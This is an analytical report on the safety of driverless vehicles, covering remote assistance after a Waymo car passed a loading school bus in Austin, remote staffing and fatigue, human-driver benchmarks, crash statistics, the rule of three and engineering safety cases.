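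If no remote operator answers, Aurora's trucks are supposed to make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway. Motional and Nuro also have their vehicles stop if they lose the connection. Markey's office takes these stops as a sign that the vehicles depend on people. They do depend on people to finish some trips, but that doesn't mean they can't stop safely on their own.

The exception is Brettin and colleagues' construction site case, in which the connection fails outside the vehicle's operational design domain. They think it is almost impossible to guarantee a reliable enough connection, so they would give the vehicle a separate system that only carries out the minimal risk manoeuvre.

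### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and it had extended both stop arms, the hinged signs on the driver's side. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no central divider. It was daylight and clear. Texas law requires drivers approaching a school bus with its signals on to stop and stay stopped.

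An empty Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction while students were boarding. The car was the first vehicle to stop, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report based partly on video. Three other cars then overtook the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"

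Before anyone answered, a fourth car passed the bus, in the lane to the Waymo car's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then replied "No". The Waymo car set off and passed while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash.

CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least two dozen school bus violations by Waymo cars in Austin by late January. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported another on 25 March. Waymo had recalled its software over this behaviour in December 2025, but in November 2026 the road safety regulator was questioning whether the recall had worked, according to Chen's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026).

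The NTSB had not determined the cause of the January incident when it published its preliminary report in March, and CBS News expected the investigation to take 12 to 14 months. Waymo told CBS News that none of the Austin cases had involved a collision and that it was confident its cars did better around school buses than human drivers. The human drivers of the other five cars also passed the bus that morning, but the Waymo car had stopped correctly and then moved off after a person gave it the wrong answer.

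### What the human check added

In this case, the car would have been safer if no remote assistant had replied before the school bus retracted its stop arms and drove away, although companies describe remote assistance as an extra layer of safety.

The question may have contributed to the mistake. It combined whether the vehicle was a school bus with whether its signals were on, so "No" could have meant that it was not a school bus or that it was one with its lights off. It also focused the agent on identifying an object. If the agent had been asked whether the car should stay where it was, they might have looked for children or stop arms.

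The agent also had to rely on what the car transmitted. The NTSB's preliminary report does not describe what the agent's screen showed, so it is unclear whether the lights and stop arms were easy to see. The four cars that had already driven past may have made the bus look inactive. Markey's office asks whether a slow connection or the agent's lack of a US driving licence played a part. A slow connection seems unlikely to have done so, since the agent was in Michigan and the bus was standing still. The licence question is open, though Waymo exempts only staff abroad from holding a US licence.

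A person who sees the scene through the car's cameras is not an independent check, because glare or an obstructed view that confuses the system may also confuse the person. If the system is unsure about one in 100 buses that have their signals on, and agents wrongly answer "No" in one in 100 of those cases, the cars would illegally pass one bus in 10,000. If agents are instead wrong in one in ten of those cases because the view is poor, the cars would pass one in 1,000. For a fleet that meets 5,000 such buses a week, illegal passes would rise from one a fortnight to five a week. These error rates are illustrative, but Waymo does report thousands of school bus encounters a week.

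Markey's office argues that the incident casts doubt on the industry's claim that vehicles reject dangerous advice. I agree, though the doubt is greater for some kinds of advice than others. If an agent suggests a path with a cyclist in it, the car can detect the cyclist and wait. But a car that asks an agent whether a signal is on, because it cannot tell, has little basis for rejecting the answer. It can still avoid hitting anything in its way, but it needs to obey a school bus's stop arm even when the road is clear, because a child may be about to run out.

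A better design would treat the two answers differently, because a wrong "No" could kill a child, while a wrong "Yes" only makes the car wait briefly behind a bus that was not loading. Waymo could let one agent's "Yes" keep the car in place but require stronger evidence for "No", such as a second agent's agreement after watching several seconds of video. Two agents could still make the same mistake from the same poor picture, so the car should wait if the doubt persists.

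Remote staff are still useful. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California, an agent in the same Michigan centre called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The child had minor injuries. A person can handle an emergency call like this much better than the car can.

### How many people a fleet needs

The number of remote staff a fleet needs depends on how often its vehicles ask for help and how long each request takes. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose 1,000 vehicles each need one minute of help every two hours. They generate 1,000 minutes of work every 120 minutes, so on average

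1,000 × 1 ÷ 120 ≈ 8.3 agents are busy.

Eight agents would not be enough, because the work would arrive slightly faster than they could do it and the queue would keep growing. Nine could keep up on average, but requests do not arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random and vary in length around one minute, a standard queueing formula gives these results:

| Agents on duty | Requests that have to wait | Average wait over all requests |
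|---|---|---|
| 9 | 76% | 68 seconds |
| 10 | 49% | 18 seconds |
| 12 | 18% | 3 seconds |
| 15 | 3% | Less than 1 second |

On an ordinary day, 15 people could answer requests from 1,000 vehicles almost immediately. The formula fails when a single cause makes many vehicles request help at once. If all 1,000 do so within ten minutes, they generate 100 minutes of work every minute, and it takes 100 agents to keep up. With 15 agents, the average wait would be about 28 minutes and the last vehicle would wait nearly an hour. Waits would be longer still if vehicles requested help more than once, as a car might in a power cut like San Francisco's when it reached another junction where the traffic lights were out.

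According to Waymo's letter, in February 2026 the company had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time and more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 per agent. At the request rate in the example, 3,000 vehicles would keep 25 agents busy, so 70 would be ample on a normal day. If every vehicle requested help within the same ten minutes, Waymo would need 300 agents, and with 70 the average wait would be about 16 minutes.

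A problem in one city is easier to manage because agents elsewhere can help. If 1,200 cars sent requests within ten minutes and all 70 agents were free, the average wait would be under four minutes. In practice, not all 70 could answer every request, because Waymo matches each one with an agent certified for that task, and only a specialist team in the US deals with collisions and the police.

Operators could keep more people on call, but it would be expensive to pay 300 people to cover an event that happens once a year. Reducing the surge is probably better. Cars could follow a default rule that does not need confirmation, or one agent could give the same instruction to every car affected by the same event. The second approach needs care, because one wrong instruction could send hundreds of cars past a hazard.

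The calculation needs an actual request rate, and Markey's office reports that all seven companies refused to disclose theirs. Waymo says that its requests per mile have fallen and that its cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests themselves before an agent answers, so the raw number is not a meaningful measure. That is a fair objection to publishing only the number of requests, but Waymo could also publish how many answers changed what a car did.

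Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. Because these figures are shares rather than rates, they show that the mix of problems has changed, but the total number of interactions could have risen or fallen.

Waymo's staffing limits how much help its remote agents can give. Seventy agents working around the clock provide about 706,000 minutes a week, and the company was then providing more than 400,000 paid trips a week. That is less than 1.8 minutes per trip, even if no agent was ever idle. The agents therefore cannot be guiding the cars for most of each journey, though in Austin a few seconds of remote help at the wrong moment were enough to cause a problem.

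A ratio of vehicles to remote supervisors that suits cars may be dangerous for aircraft, which cannot stop while they wait for a response. Operators should therefore limit the number of aircraft per supervisor so that no aircraft waits longer than is safe, even during the worst surge in requests they expect.

### Several vehicles at once

Operators could also ask each person to handle several requests at once. Colley and colleagues tested this with 23 people who guided simulated cars through motorway roadworks. Each participant handled one to four cars at a time and had two minutes to get them all through. They directed the cars by drawing a path with the mouse, placing a series of points for the car to follow, or choosing among paths the software proposed.

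The participants could manage several cars, but they performed worse as the number rose. The researchers had already found in trial runs that four at once was very demanding. Participants preferred choosing among proposed paths, and they completed the fewest requests when they drew the path themselves, probably because drawing took at least ten inputs per car at the normal zoom level, while choosing took at least three. Operators may therefore gain more from better software than from asking staff to divide their attention.

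The experiment left out connection delays, which would make the task harder. None of the participants had a background in the industry, and trained agents would probably do better. Colley and colleagues also describe an earlier Swedish project in which 15 people monitored ten automated trucks and had to help with five events. The participants complained that they lacked an all-round view and did not know when the truck could take over again.

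*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared ground vehicles with drones. Eighteen students and researchers watched for other vehicles converging on the one they were monitoring, and reported lower awareness and a higher workload with the drone. This was partly due to the test design, since hazards could come from 14 positions at three heights around the drone but only 8 around the car. Real airspace has the same extra dimension, though it is usually emptier.

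Participants who wore a vest that vibrated on the side of the hazard rated their awareness higher, with no increase in workload, even when the screens were off. But the vest indicated where the hazard was, which a real system could do only if it had already detected it. Such self-ratings also tend to reflect confidence more than accuracy.

### Watching or waiting

People are bad at watching for something that rarely happens. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about one double jump in six during the first half hour and about one in four after that. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*.

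Railways offer a closer comparison. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (Bosch, Kruschka and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of trains that accelerate and brake automatically while the driver supervises. Drivers reported a lower workload but more fatigue than at a higher level of automation, and the researchers linked the fatigue to monotony. In simulated automated cars, similarly undemanding conditions made drivers react more slowly to unexpected hazards and collide more often.

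Waymo avoids part of this problem because its agents do not watch cars continuously. They wait for a request, answer it and return to a pool, so they do not have to notice that something is wrong. However, they have not seen what happened before the request. An agent who had been watching the Austin car might have seen the bus's lights start to flash and its arms swing out.

People need time to understand a traffic scene. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed 34 people clips of motorway traffic lasting 1 to 20 seconds and asked them to place the surrounding cars on a plan. Their accuracy improved with longer clips up to about 7 to 12 seconds, and their estimates of the other cars' speeds were still improving at 20 seconds. An agent can answer a question about a bus's lights without a full picture of the traffic, but one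 who answers in two or three seconds probably knows little else about the scene.

Whether on-call staff or continuous watching is better depends on the vehicle. On-call staff suit a car that can detect when it may be making a mistake and stop. They cannot help when the car fails to detect its mistake, because it does not alert them. Someone watching continuously could in principle catch such mistakes, but they would have to be alert, have few vehicles to follow and have enough time to act, and there is rarely enough time at motorway speed.

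### Night shifts

A fleet that runs around the clock needs remote staff who work at night or in another time zone. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four days a week. May Mobility's work only during the day and get a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Tesla's staff typically spend 7.5 hours of a shift at their desks. All three companies told Markey that staff can report fatigue, and Aurora and Tesla said that staff who report it do not have to keep working or will not face retaliation.

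Self-reporting helps only if people recognise that they are tired. Railways have long required drivers to press a pedal or button at intervals to show that they are alert, but Bosch and colleagues cite research showing that drivers learn to do this automatically while their attention lapses. A remote centre that checked alertness by asking staff to click a box would have the same problem.

Bosch and colleagues tried to measure fatigue directly in 14 professional drivers in a simulator and 6 on a real railway. Each drove, did a demanding listening and memory task for an hour, and drove again. Heart rate variability and breathing rate changed as expected in both settings. Brain activity, blinking and behaviour showed no clear pattern. The samples were small, and an hour of hard mental work tires people differently from a quiet night at a screen. The study supports further trials of heart and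 breathing monitors, but does not show that they would detect a drowsy remote agent.

Simulator studies are generally poorly suited to this question. Wang and colleagues' sessions lasted two hours at most and Colley and colleagues' about 80 minutes, while a real shift may last 12 hours and follow several others. Participants also know that something will happen soon, have not slept badly during the day before a night shift, and cannot hurt anyone by making a mistake. Experimenters can reproduce some of the conditions of real shifts, but keeping a large group on nights for weeks is expensive.

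Sample size is a problem too. If agents gave a wrong answer to one request in 1,000 during the day and two in 1,000 at night, researchers would need about 23,500 answers from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The participants in Colley and colleagues' experiment handled 690 requests in total.

The companies are in a much better position to find out. Aurora records every remote assistance session, May Mobility keeps a database of them, and Motional measures how long its staff take to connect and resolve a request. The companies could have reviewers who don't know when the agent gave each answer check a random sample, then compare error rates by time of day and hours into the shift. Blanco and colleagues used much the same method for truck drivers.

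Such a comparison could also test whether overseas centres help. When it is 3 a.m. in San Francisco, it is early evening in the Philippines, so Waymo could cover the American night with staff working their own afternoon and evening. If it uses those centres during the American day, their staff have to work at night. The agent in Michigan answered the Austin car at 8:55 a.m. local time, which could have been the start of a day shift or the end of a night shift.

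## How safe is safe enough, and how much evidence shows it

A fleet's crash rate, or the error rate of its remote staff, means little without something to compare it with. Aviation regulators set numerical limits on how often equipment may fail, but people judge road vehicles mostly against human drivers. The choice of human driver matters, because a system can be safer than one kind and more dangerous than another.

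### Four benchmarks

The average driver is the easiest benchmark to measure, because it takes only counts of crashes and miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives about 6.7 million police-reported crashes a year in the US over some 3.2 trillion miles, or 2.1 per million miles. But the average includes people who are drunk, half asleep or looking at a phone. Roughly 30% of US road deaths involve a drunk driver, although drunk drivers cover a far smaller share of the miles.

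The *rested and attentive driver* benchmark leaves out tired or distracted drivers. It seems the natural benchmark for a truck whose maker advertises that it needs no rest, since rest rules already try to keep tired drivers off the road. It is hard to measure because nobody records how many miles people drive while alert.

The *competent and careful driver*, the kind of benchmark that the UN's new regulation uses, is a standard of behaviour rather than a statistic. Investigators ask what such a driver would have done in a particular situation, including how fast they would have approached it.

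*Net reduction in harm* means fewer deaths and injuries overall once the vehicles are in service. Kalra and Groves, of the American research organisation RAND, argued in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) that waiting for nearly perfect cars would lead to more deaths than releasing cars slightly safer than the average driver. The main objection is that total harm can fall while some people, such as pedestrians, face more danger.

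The net effect also depends on how far the cars drive empty and which trips they replace. In California, Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles empty. If a robotaxi has 80% fewer crashes per mile but drives two miles for every mile with a passenger, it has only 60% fewer crashes per passenger mile. That is still a large gain if the passenger would otherwise have driven, but perhaps a loss if they would have taken a train.

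An example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose that of every 100 serious crashes, 30 involve a drunk driver, 15 involve a tired driver and 10 involve a distracted driver, with no overlap, and that these groups drive 2%, 4% and 10% of all miles. These figures are illustrative, though the real share of traffic deaths involving a drunk driver is close to 30%.

| Compared with | Crashes | Share of miles | Crash rate (average = 100) | A system 40% safer than average is |
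|---|---|---|---|---|
| All drivers | 100 | 100% | 100 | Safer |
| Sober drivers | 70 | 98% | 71 | Safer |
| Sober, rested and attentive drivers | 45 | 84% | 54 | More dangerous |

This system would prevent many crashes if it replaced drivers at random, but a haulier whose drivers are sober, rested and attentive would have more crashes after switching to it.

### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left into 24th Street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite direction. The girl got out of the last one, crossed in front of that vehicle and ran into the street from behind a large SUV. The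 Waymo car braked from 17 mph but struck her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car was traveling at under 6 mph at contact. Waymo says its peer-reviewed model of a fully attentive human driver predicts about 14 mph in the same situation, and presents the difference as a safety benefit. The NTSB's preliminary report gives no impact speed, and The Robot Report noted that the 14 mph figure was hard to verify because Waymo had not released a video.

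The figure is plausible, though. If the car and the model driver both brake at about 8 metres per second squared, the driver only has to start braking about a quarter of a second later than the car to hit the child at 14 mph. A computer could easily react that much faster than an attentive person.

Waymo's comparison starts both drivers at 17 mph, but a careful driver might have been going more slowly. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car exercised "appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time (*ODI Resume*, 2026). The opening document mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, all of which would warn a careful driver that a child might run out.

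Waymo's car could have stopped before the point of contact if it had been travelling slightly slower. Equally hard braking over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by the same amount, whatever the starting speed. The car slowed from 17 to 6 mph, which reduced the square of its speed by 17² − 6² = 253. At 15 mph, the square of its speed would have been only 15² = 225, so the same braking would have stopped it in time. The same is true of any starting speed below about 16 mph.

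A human could also have avoided the collision by driving more slowly. If the human driver in Waymo's model takes one second to react and then brakes as hard as the car did, that driver would have stopped in time from 13 mph. These rough estimates rely on the speeds Waymo reported and assume that the girl would have been in the same place when a slower vehicle arrived.

So the car did better than an attentive driver travelling at 17 mph but worse than one who had slowed to 13 mph. Waymo's claim can be correct even if the car did not drive carefully enough.

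The speed limit doesn't settle it either. The car was in a 25-mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* inferred that it had probably been speeding moments earlier. That is possible, but the car could also have left the slower zone at 15 mph and accelerated gently to 17 before the girl appeared.

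The car was travelling 8 mph below the limit, and police told the Santa Monica Daily Press that the girl had crossed away from both the crosswalk and the crossing guard. Many human drivers would probably have gone no slower. That would help Waymo if its car were judged by the standard of an average driver, but a careful driver is expected to allow for children crossing like this.

NHTSA later asked Waymo how its cars identify school zones and groups of children, but the public copy of Waymo's reply omits the answers. Those answers matter more than the 14 mph estimate, because a rule to slow down near schools at drop-off time would apply to every car in the fleet.

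### The rule of three

One collision cannot show how often a fleet hits people, and a period without collisions can be misleading too. Suppose a vehicle has crashes at a constant average rate of *λ* per mile. The chance that it drives *n* miles without one is *e*^(−*λn*). This chance falls to 5% when *λn* is about 3, so with no events in *n* miles, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about

3/*n* per mile.

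Under the *rule of three*, if a fleet completes n miles or flight hours without a crash, the upper limit on its crash rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were above that limit, a crash-free record of that length would occur less than 5% of the time. The true rate may be far lower, but the record alone is not enough to establish that.

In January 2026 Aurora reported 250,000 driverless miles without a collision attributed to its system. By the rule of three, this excludes, with 95% confidence, only rates above one such collision per 83,000 miles. Aurora had passed 500,000 miles by October. If it had still had no such collisions at that point, the limit would be one per 167,000 miles.

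The national average of 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles is one per 476,000 miles. Since a typical crash has roughly one driver at fault, this is a reasonable benchmark for collisions attributed to a single system. Aurora's October record is therefore compatible with a rate nearly three times the national average. Half a million miles is too few to show that the trucks are even average, though it is encouraging that nothing has gone badly wrong.

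Measuring the rate of fatal crashes takes far more miles than measuring the rate of less serious ones, because fatal crashes are rare. The US had 1.34 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2022, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, and NHTSA's early estimates show a fall to about 1.2 in 2024 and 1.06 in the first half of 2025. Roughly 1.8 large trucks were involved in fatal crashes per 100 million truck miles in 2022.

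| Event | Human rate | Miles without one needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash, all vehicles | 2.1 per million miles | 1.4 million |
| Large truck in a fatal crash | 1.8 per 100 million truck miles | 170 million |
| Road death, 2024 rate | 1.2 per 100 million miles | 250 million |
| Road death, early 2025 rate | 1.06 per 100 million miles | 283 million |

If Aurora had 200 trucks that each drove 1,000 miles a day, they would take almost three and a half years to cover 250 million miles. The lower the death rate for human drivers, the more miles the trucks would need to drive to show that they are safer.

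The rule is much older than driverless cars, but Kalra and Paddock, also of RAND, applied it to them in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Using the death rate at the time, 1.09 per 100 million miles, they arrived at 275 million miles. They also showed that a record with no deaths requires the fewest miles. To have an 80% chance of demonstrating that a system causes 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, a developer would need about 11 billion miles.

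A larger improvement takes far fewer miles to demonstrate. By a similar calculation, at the 2024 death rate, a system with 80% fewer deaths would need only about 525 million miles to have at least the same chance of being shown to be safer than human drivers. The death count from a few years of large-scale service could therefore be enough to show that a very safe system is safer than human drivers, but it might never be enough for a system that is only slightly safer.

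### What the robotaxi studies found

Waymo is the only company with enough driverless miles for a detailed comparison with human drivers. The latest large peer-reviewed study, by Kusano and colleagues (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and compared Waymo's cars with people driving on the same kinds of streets in the same cities. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction in serious-injury crashes was wide, from 39% to 99%, because there were so few of these crashes. The researchers worked for Waymo, which paid for the study.

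Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026, using methods from the published papers. The new results have not been peer-reviewed. The counts below were calculated from the company's percentages. The intervals leave out uncertainty in the human benchmark, so they are somewhat too narrow.

| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction (95% interval) |
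|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79% to 85%) |

Insurance claims provide a separate check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re that covered 25.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population. The reductions were nearly as large, at 86% and 90%, when compared with recent human-driven cars that had modern driver assistance. The 92% figure is based on two injury claims where the researchers expected about 26, which gives an interval of roughly 72% to 99%.

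The most independent result comes from Teoh and colleagues (2026) at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), they found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than among human drivers in the same areas and years. This reduction is smaller than Waymo's, but the crashes counted include minor ones. An earlier Waymo study of 7.1 million miles also found a smaller reduction in police-reported crashes (55%) than in crashes with injuries (80%).

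Jang's preprint compares the kinds of crash instead of their rates, and covers every company that reports driverless crashes to NHTSA. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, 0.19 to 0.56 times as large depending on the definitions. Waymo counted 2 single-vehicle injury crashes where human drivers would have had 72, which is consistent with this. Running off an empty road is typical of drivers who fall asleep, so this is some of the better evidence that automation removes the kind of crash that rest rules try to prevent.

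The benefit was smaller in rear-end crashes. Waymo's cars were in 88 that caused injuries, against 169 expected, and these made up nearly half of all their injury crashes. Usually the other driver failed to stop. Jang estimates that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind. But if driverless cars sometimes brake abruptly, they may contribute to crashes blamed on the other driver.

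### How well the comparisons hold up

Waymo's human benchmarks exclude motorways, and the company adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The adjustment is sensible, but the results depend heavily on it. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 90% below the benchmark of 6.71. In Los Angeles they had 0.86, 65% below the benchmark of 2.49. Most of the difference between these reductions comes from the human benchmarks. Measured against the Los Angeles benchmark, San Francisco's reduction would be 73%.

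The results also apply only to the mapped city streets where the data were collected. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's motorways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that three cars entered an active construction closure and another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo said the construction-zone encounters caused no injuries or collisions. If so, a crash count would not include them, even though the department considered the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety".

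Companies must report even very minor driverless crashes, but human drivers often do not call the police after a crash. Waymo therefore assumes that police records miss 32% of injury crashes and raises its benchmark for human drivers accordingly. Without this adjustment, the benchmark falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's reduction relative to the benchmark then falls from 82% to 74%, so most of the reduction does not depend on the adjustment.

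Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries, which probably understates its advantage. But it confirms those injuries from police reports and classes a case as "unknown" until it has the report, so the count of three could rise.

The companies also write the crash descriptions that researchers rely on. Jang classified these descriptions with a language model and found that they did not mention the police in 46% of the crashes in which a police agency was involved. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other one, but the model identified only 7 of these from the text. Researchers should therefore prefer the structured data fields, as Jang did for the rear-end estimate.

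An empty car has no occupants to injure. About half of the driverless crashes in Jang's data involved an empty vehicle. Among the more severe crashes, 14% of those with an empty driverless vehicle caused an injury, compared with 44% of those with an occupied driverless vehicle and 66% of crashes of human-driven vehicles. Jang attributes about 42% of the apparent difference in severity to empty vehicles.

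Combining this with Waymo's data gives a rough lower estimate of the reduction in injuries. If all the cars had carried passengers and injuries had risen in line with Jang's figures, Waymo's injury rate would be about 1.04 per million miles, and the reduction would fall from 82% to 72%. Also removing the adjustment for under-reporting lowers it to about 59%. That would put Waymo at 41 in the illustrative table of benchmarks, still below the 54 for sober, rested and attentive drivers, but no longer by a wide margin. The estimate is deliberately harsh, because police certainly miss some crashes and driving without passengers does make any given mile safer.

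**Software changes.** Waymo's totals combine years of driving by different versions of its software, and a new version may be better or worse than the last. Most of the school bus violations that NHTSA is reviewing happened after Waymo said it had fully installed its software fix, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026.

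A large fleet can collect new evidence quickly. Waymo added about 100 million miles to its total in the first half of 2026. At its usual rate, that distance would produce about 67 injury crashes. If an update doubled that rate, half a year of data would show it clearly, provided Waymo published results by software version. At the national rate, those miles would involve only about one death, so they could not show whether an update had doubled the risk of death.

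**Rare severe events.** At the 2024 national rate, 271.3 million miles would involve about three deaths. Zero deaths over that distance would therefore only just show that Waymo's cars beat that rate, and the record includes a death if crashes that other people caused are counted. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo car, and a person in another vehicle died. Counting that death raises the upper limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and the mileage needed from 250 million to about 395 million.

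Serious injuries are more common than deaths, and 3 when 58 were expected is strong evidence of a real reduction. It is reasonable to expect fewer deaths too, although a defect shared across the fleet could cause several at once.

### Heavy trucks on 15-hour runs

The robotaxi results show that an automated driving system can be much safer than the average driver on city streets. They provide little evidence about Aurora's trucks, which use different software and sensors from the robotaxis and spend most of their time on motorways. A loaded truck needs more room to stop than a car and can jackknife or roll over, so driverless trucks may not match the robotaxis' near absence of single-vehicle crashes. Waymo's cars also had trouble at construction zones when they began driving on motorways, and a truck on a long night run is likely to encounter such zones.

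Waymo's cars also run day and night, but they return to depots in the same city, where staff can clean and inspect them. Published crash rates are not broken down by hours since the last inspection. Even a full year of robotaxi data would therefore not show whether risk rises between the 11th and 15th hours of a continuous trip.

About 267 miles of each 1,000-mile run to Phoenix come after the 11th hour. To show from those late miles alone that its trucks have fewer police-reported crashes than the national average, Aurora would need about 5,400 trips without a police-reported crash. Two hundred trucks each making one trip a day could finish those in under a month. They would need about 625,000 trips, or eight and a half years, to show the same for fatal crashes. Aurora could learn fairly soon whether ordinary crashes become more common late in a run, but regulators will have to judge the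 risk of fatal ones on evidence other than mileage.

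## Safety cases and approval of driverless road vehicles

If a developer cannot show from mileage alone that its trucks rarely kill people, it needs other evidence, such as laboratory tests, simulations, inspection records and the failure rates of parts. A *safety case* combines this evidence into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms since the early 1990s, in response to the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people.

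### How a safety case works

A safety case has claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. Suppose a developer claims that its truck can stop for any stationary object in its path at 65 miles an hour. One test report shows that the truck brakes to a stop in 85 metres, and another shows that its sensors detect such objects at 150 metres. The argument is that the system needs half a second to react, during which the truck travels about 15 metres, so it stops about 50 metres short of the object.

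The claim can be false even if both reports are accurate. If the tests took place on a dry road and rain halves the braking force, the truck needs more than 180 metres to stop in the rain. The developer would have to limit the claim to dry roads or make the truck slow to about 58 miles an hour when it rains.

Engineers use the term *defeater* for a finding that would overturn a claim or break the argument for it. A good safety case lists its defeaters in advance. The company then knows what to look for, and such a finding is harder to explain away later.

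### A case for 15 hours without a stop

A developer might claim that a truck may run nonstop for 15 hours from Fort Worth to Phoenix, within its operational design domain, and that its risk of a serious crash stays below a stated limit in every hour. The developer could divide this claim into smaller ones.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The sensors stay clean and aligned, or the truck notices that they have not | Road tests with mud and deliberately misaligned sensors; enough washer fluid for the trip | Inspectors in Phoenix find a dirty or crooked sensor that the truck did not report |
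| The software works as well in the 15th hour as in the first | A test of the complete system for several times as long as it will run between restarts | Memory use or a clock error keeps growing and would reach its limit before the next restart |
| The backups work when the truck needs them | A full test before each departure; measured failure rates; separate power supplies and software | A technician finds a dead backup that had passed its self-test, or one cause disables both computers |
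| The brakes, tyres and load stay sound | Temperature, pressure and load sensors, checked against what inspectors find after each trip | Inspectors find a hot wheel or loose strap that no sensor reported |
| The truck can reach a safe stop from anywhere on the route | A survey of shoulders and exits; driving tests with failed parts | On some stretch, the next safe place is further away than the backup power lasts |
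| The people who support the trip are fit to do so | Work schedules; reviews of remote staff's answers by time of day | Staff give more wrong answers at 4 a.m. than the case assumes |

The argument is that a truck in good order at departure will stay safe if none of the listed conditions gets worse unnoticed. This holds only if the list is complete, and this one omits fire, cyberattack and a storm that the forecast missed. Much of a reviewer's job is to find such omissions.

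The evidence also has to be good enough to support its subclaim. The alignment monitor that Tahiraj and colleagues tested would not support the subclaim about sensors, because it caught only a quarter of lidars tilted purely up or down.

Suppose the developer allows the truck to lose both steering computers at most 10⁻⁷ times per hour, or once in ten million hours. If each computer fails once in 10,000 hours, an illustrative rate, and the backup is fully tested every 15 hours, independent failures would disable both 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour. Common-cause failures can then add at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, so no more than one computer failure in 4,000 may have a cause that disables both.

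Testing cannot establish that. By the rule of three, the developer would need to see 12,000 main computer failures, none of them shared with the second computer. Two hundred trucks running 20 hours a day would take about 80 years to produce that many. The developer has to argue from the design instead, by showing that the two computers have different software, separate power and no common cable or cooling fan. This argument can fail if an engineer finds a part that both computers share.

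A developer could work up to the full 15 hours by first inspecting trucks at El Paso, roughly nine hours from Fort Worth, and dropping that inspection once enough trucks had arrived there without hidden faults. It could then test the whole claim, including anything the list had missed, by measuring the rate of hard braking and near misses in each hour since inspection.

### Three standards for three kinds of danger

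Developers can build much of such a case from existing engineering standards, which deal with different questions.

ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers failures of a vehicle's electronics. Under the standard, engineers grade each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it matters, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. A driverless truck has no driver to avoid the harm, so a hazard can receive a stricter grade than it would in the same truck with a person at the wheel.

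For the strictest grade, ISO 26262 sets a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous random hardware failures per hour. The truck in the example misses this target even without common-cause failures. To meet it, the truck would need a full test of the backup every two hours, or computers that fail only about once in 27,000 hours.

ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a system is working without a fault. For example, a camera may work perfectly and still miss a pedestrian against a low sun. The Cruise crash is another example, since nothing in the car had failed. Engineers who follow the standard look for known hazardous situations and, with more difficulty, for ones nobody has thought of.

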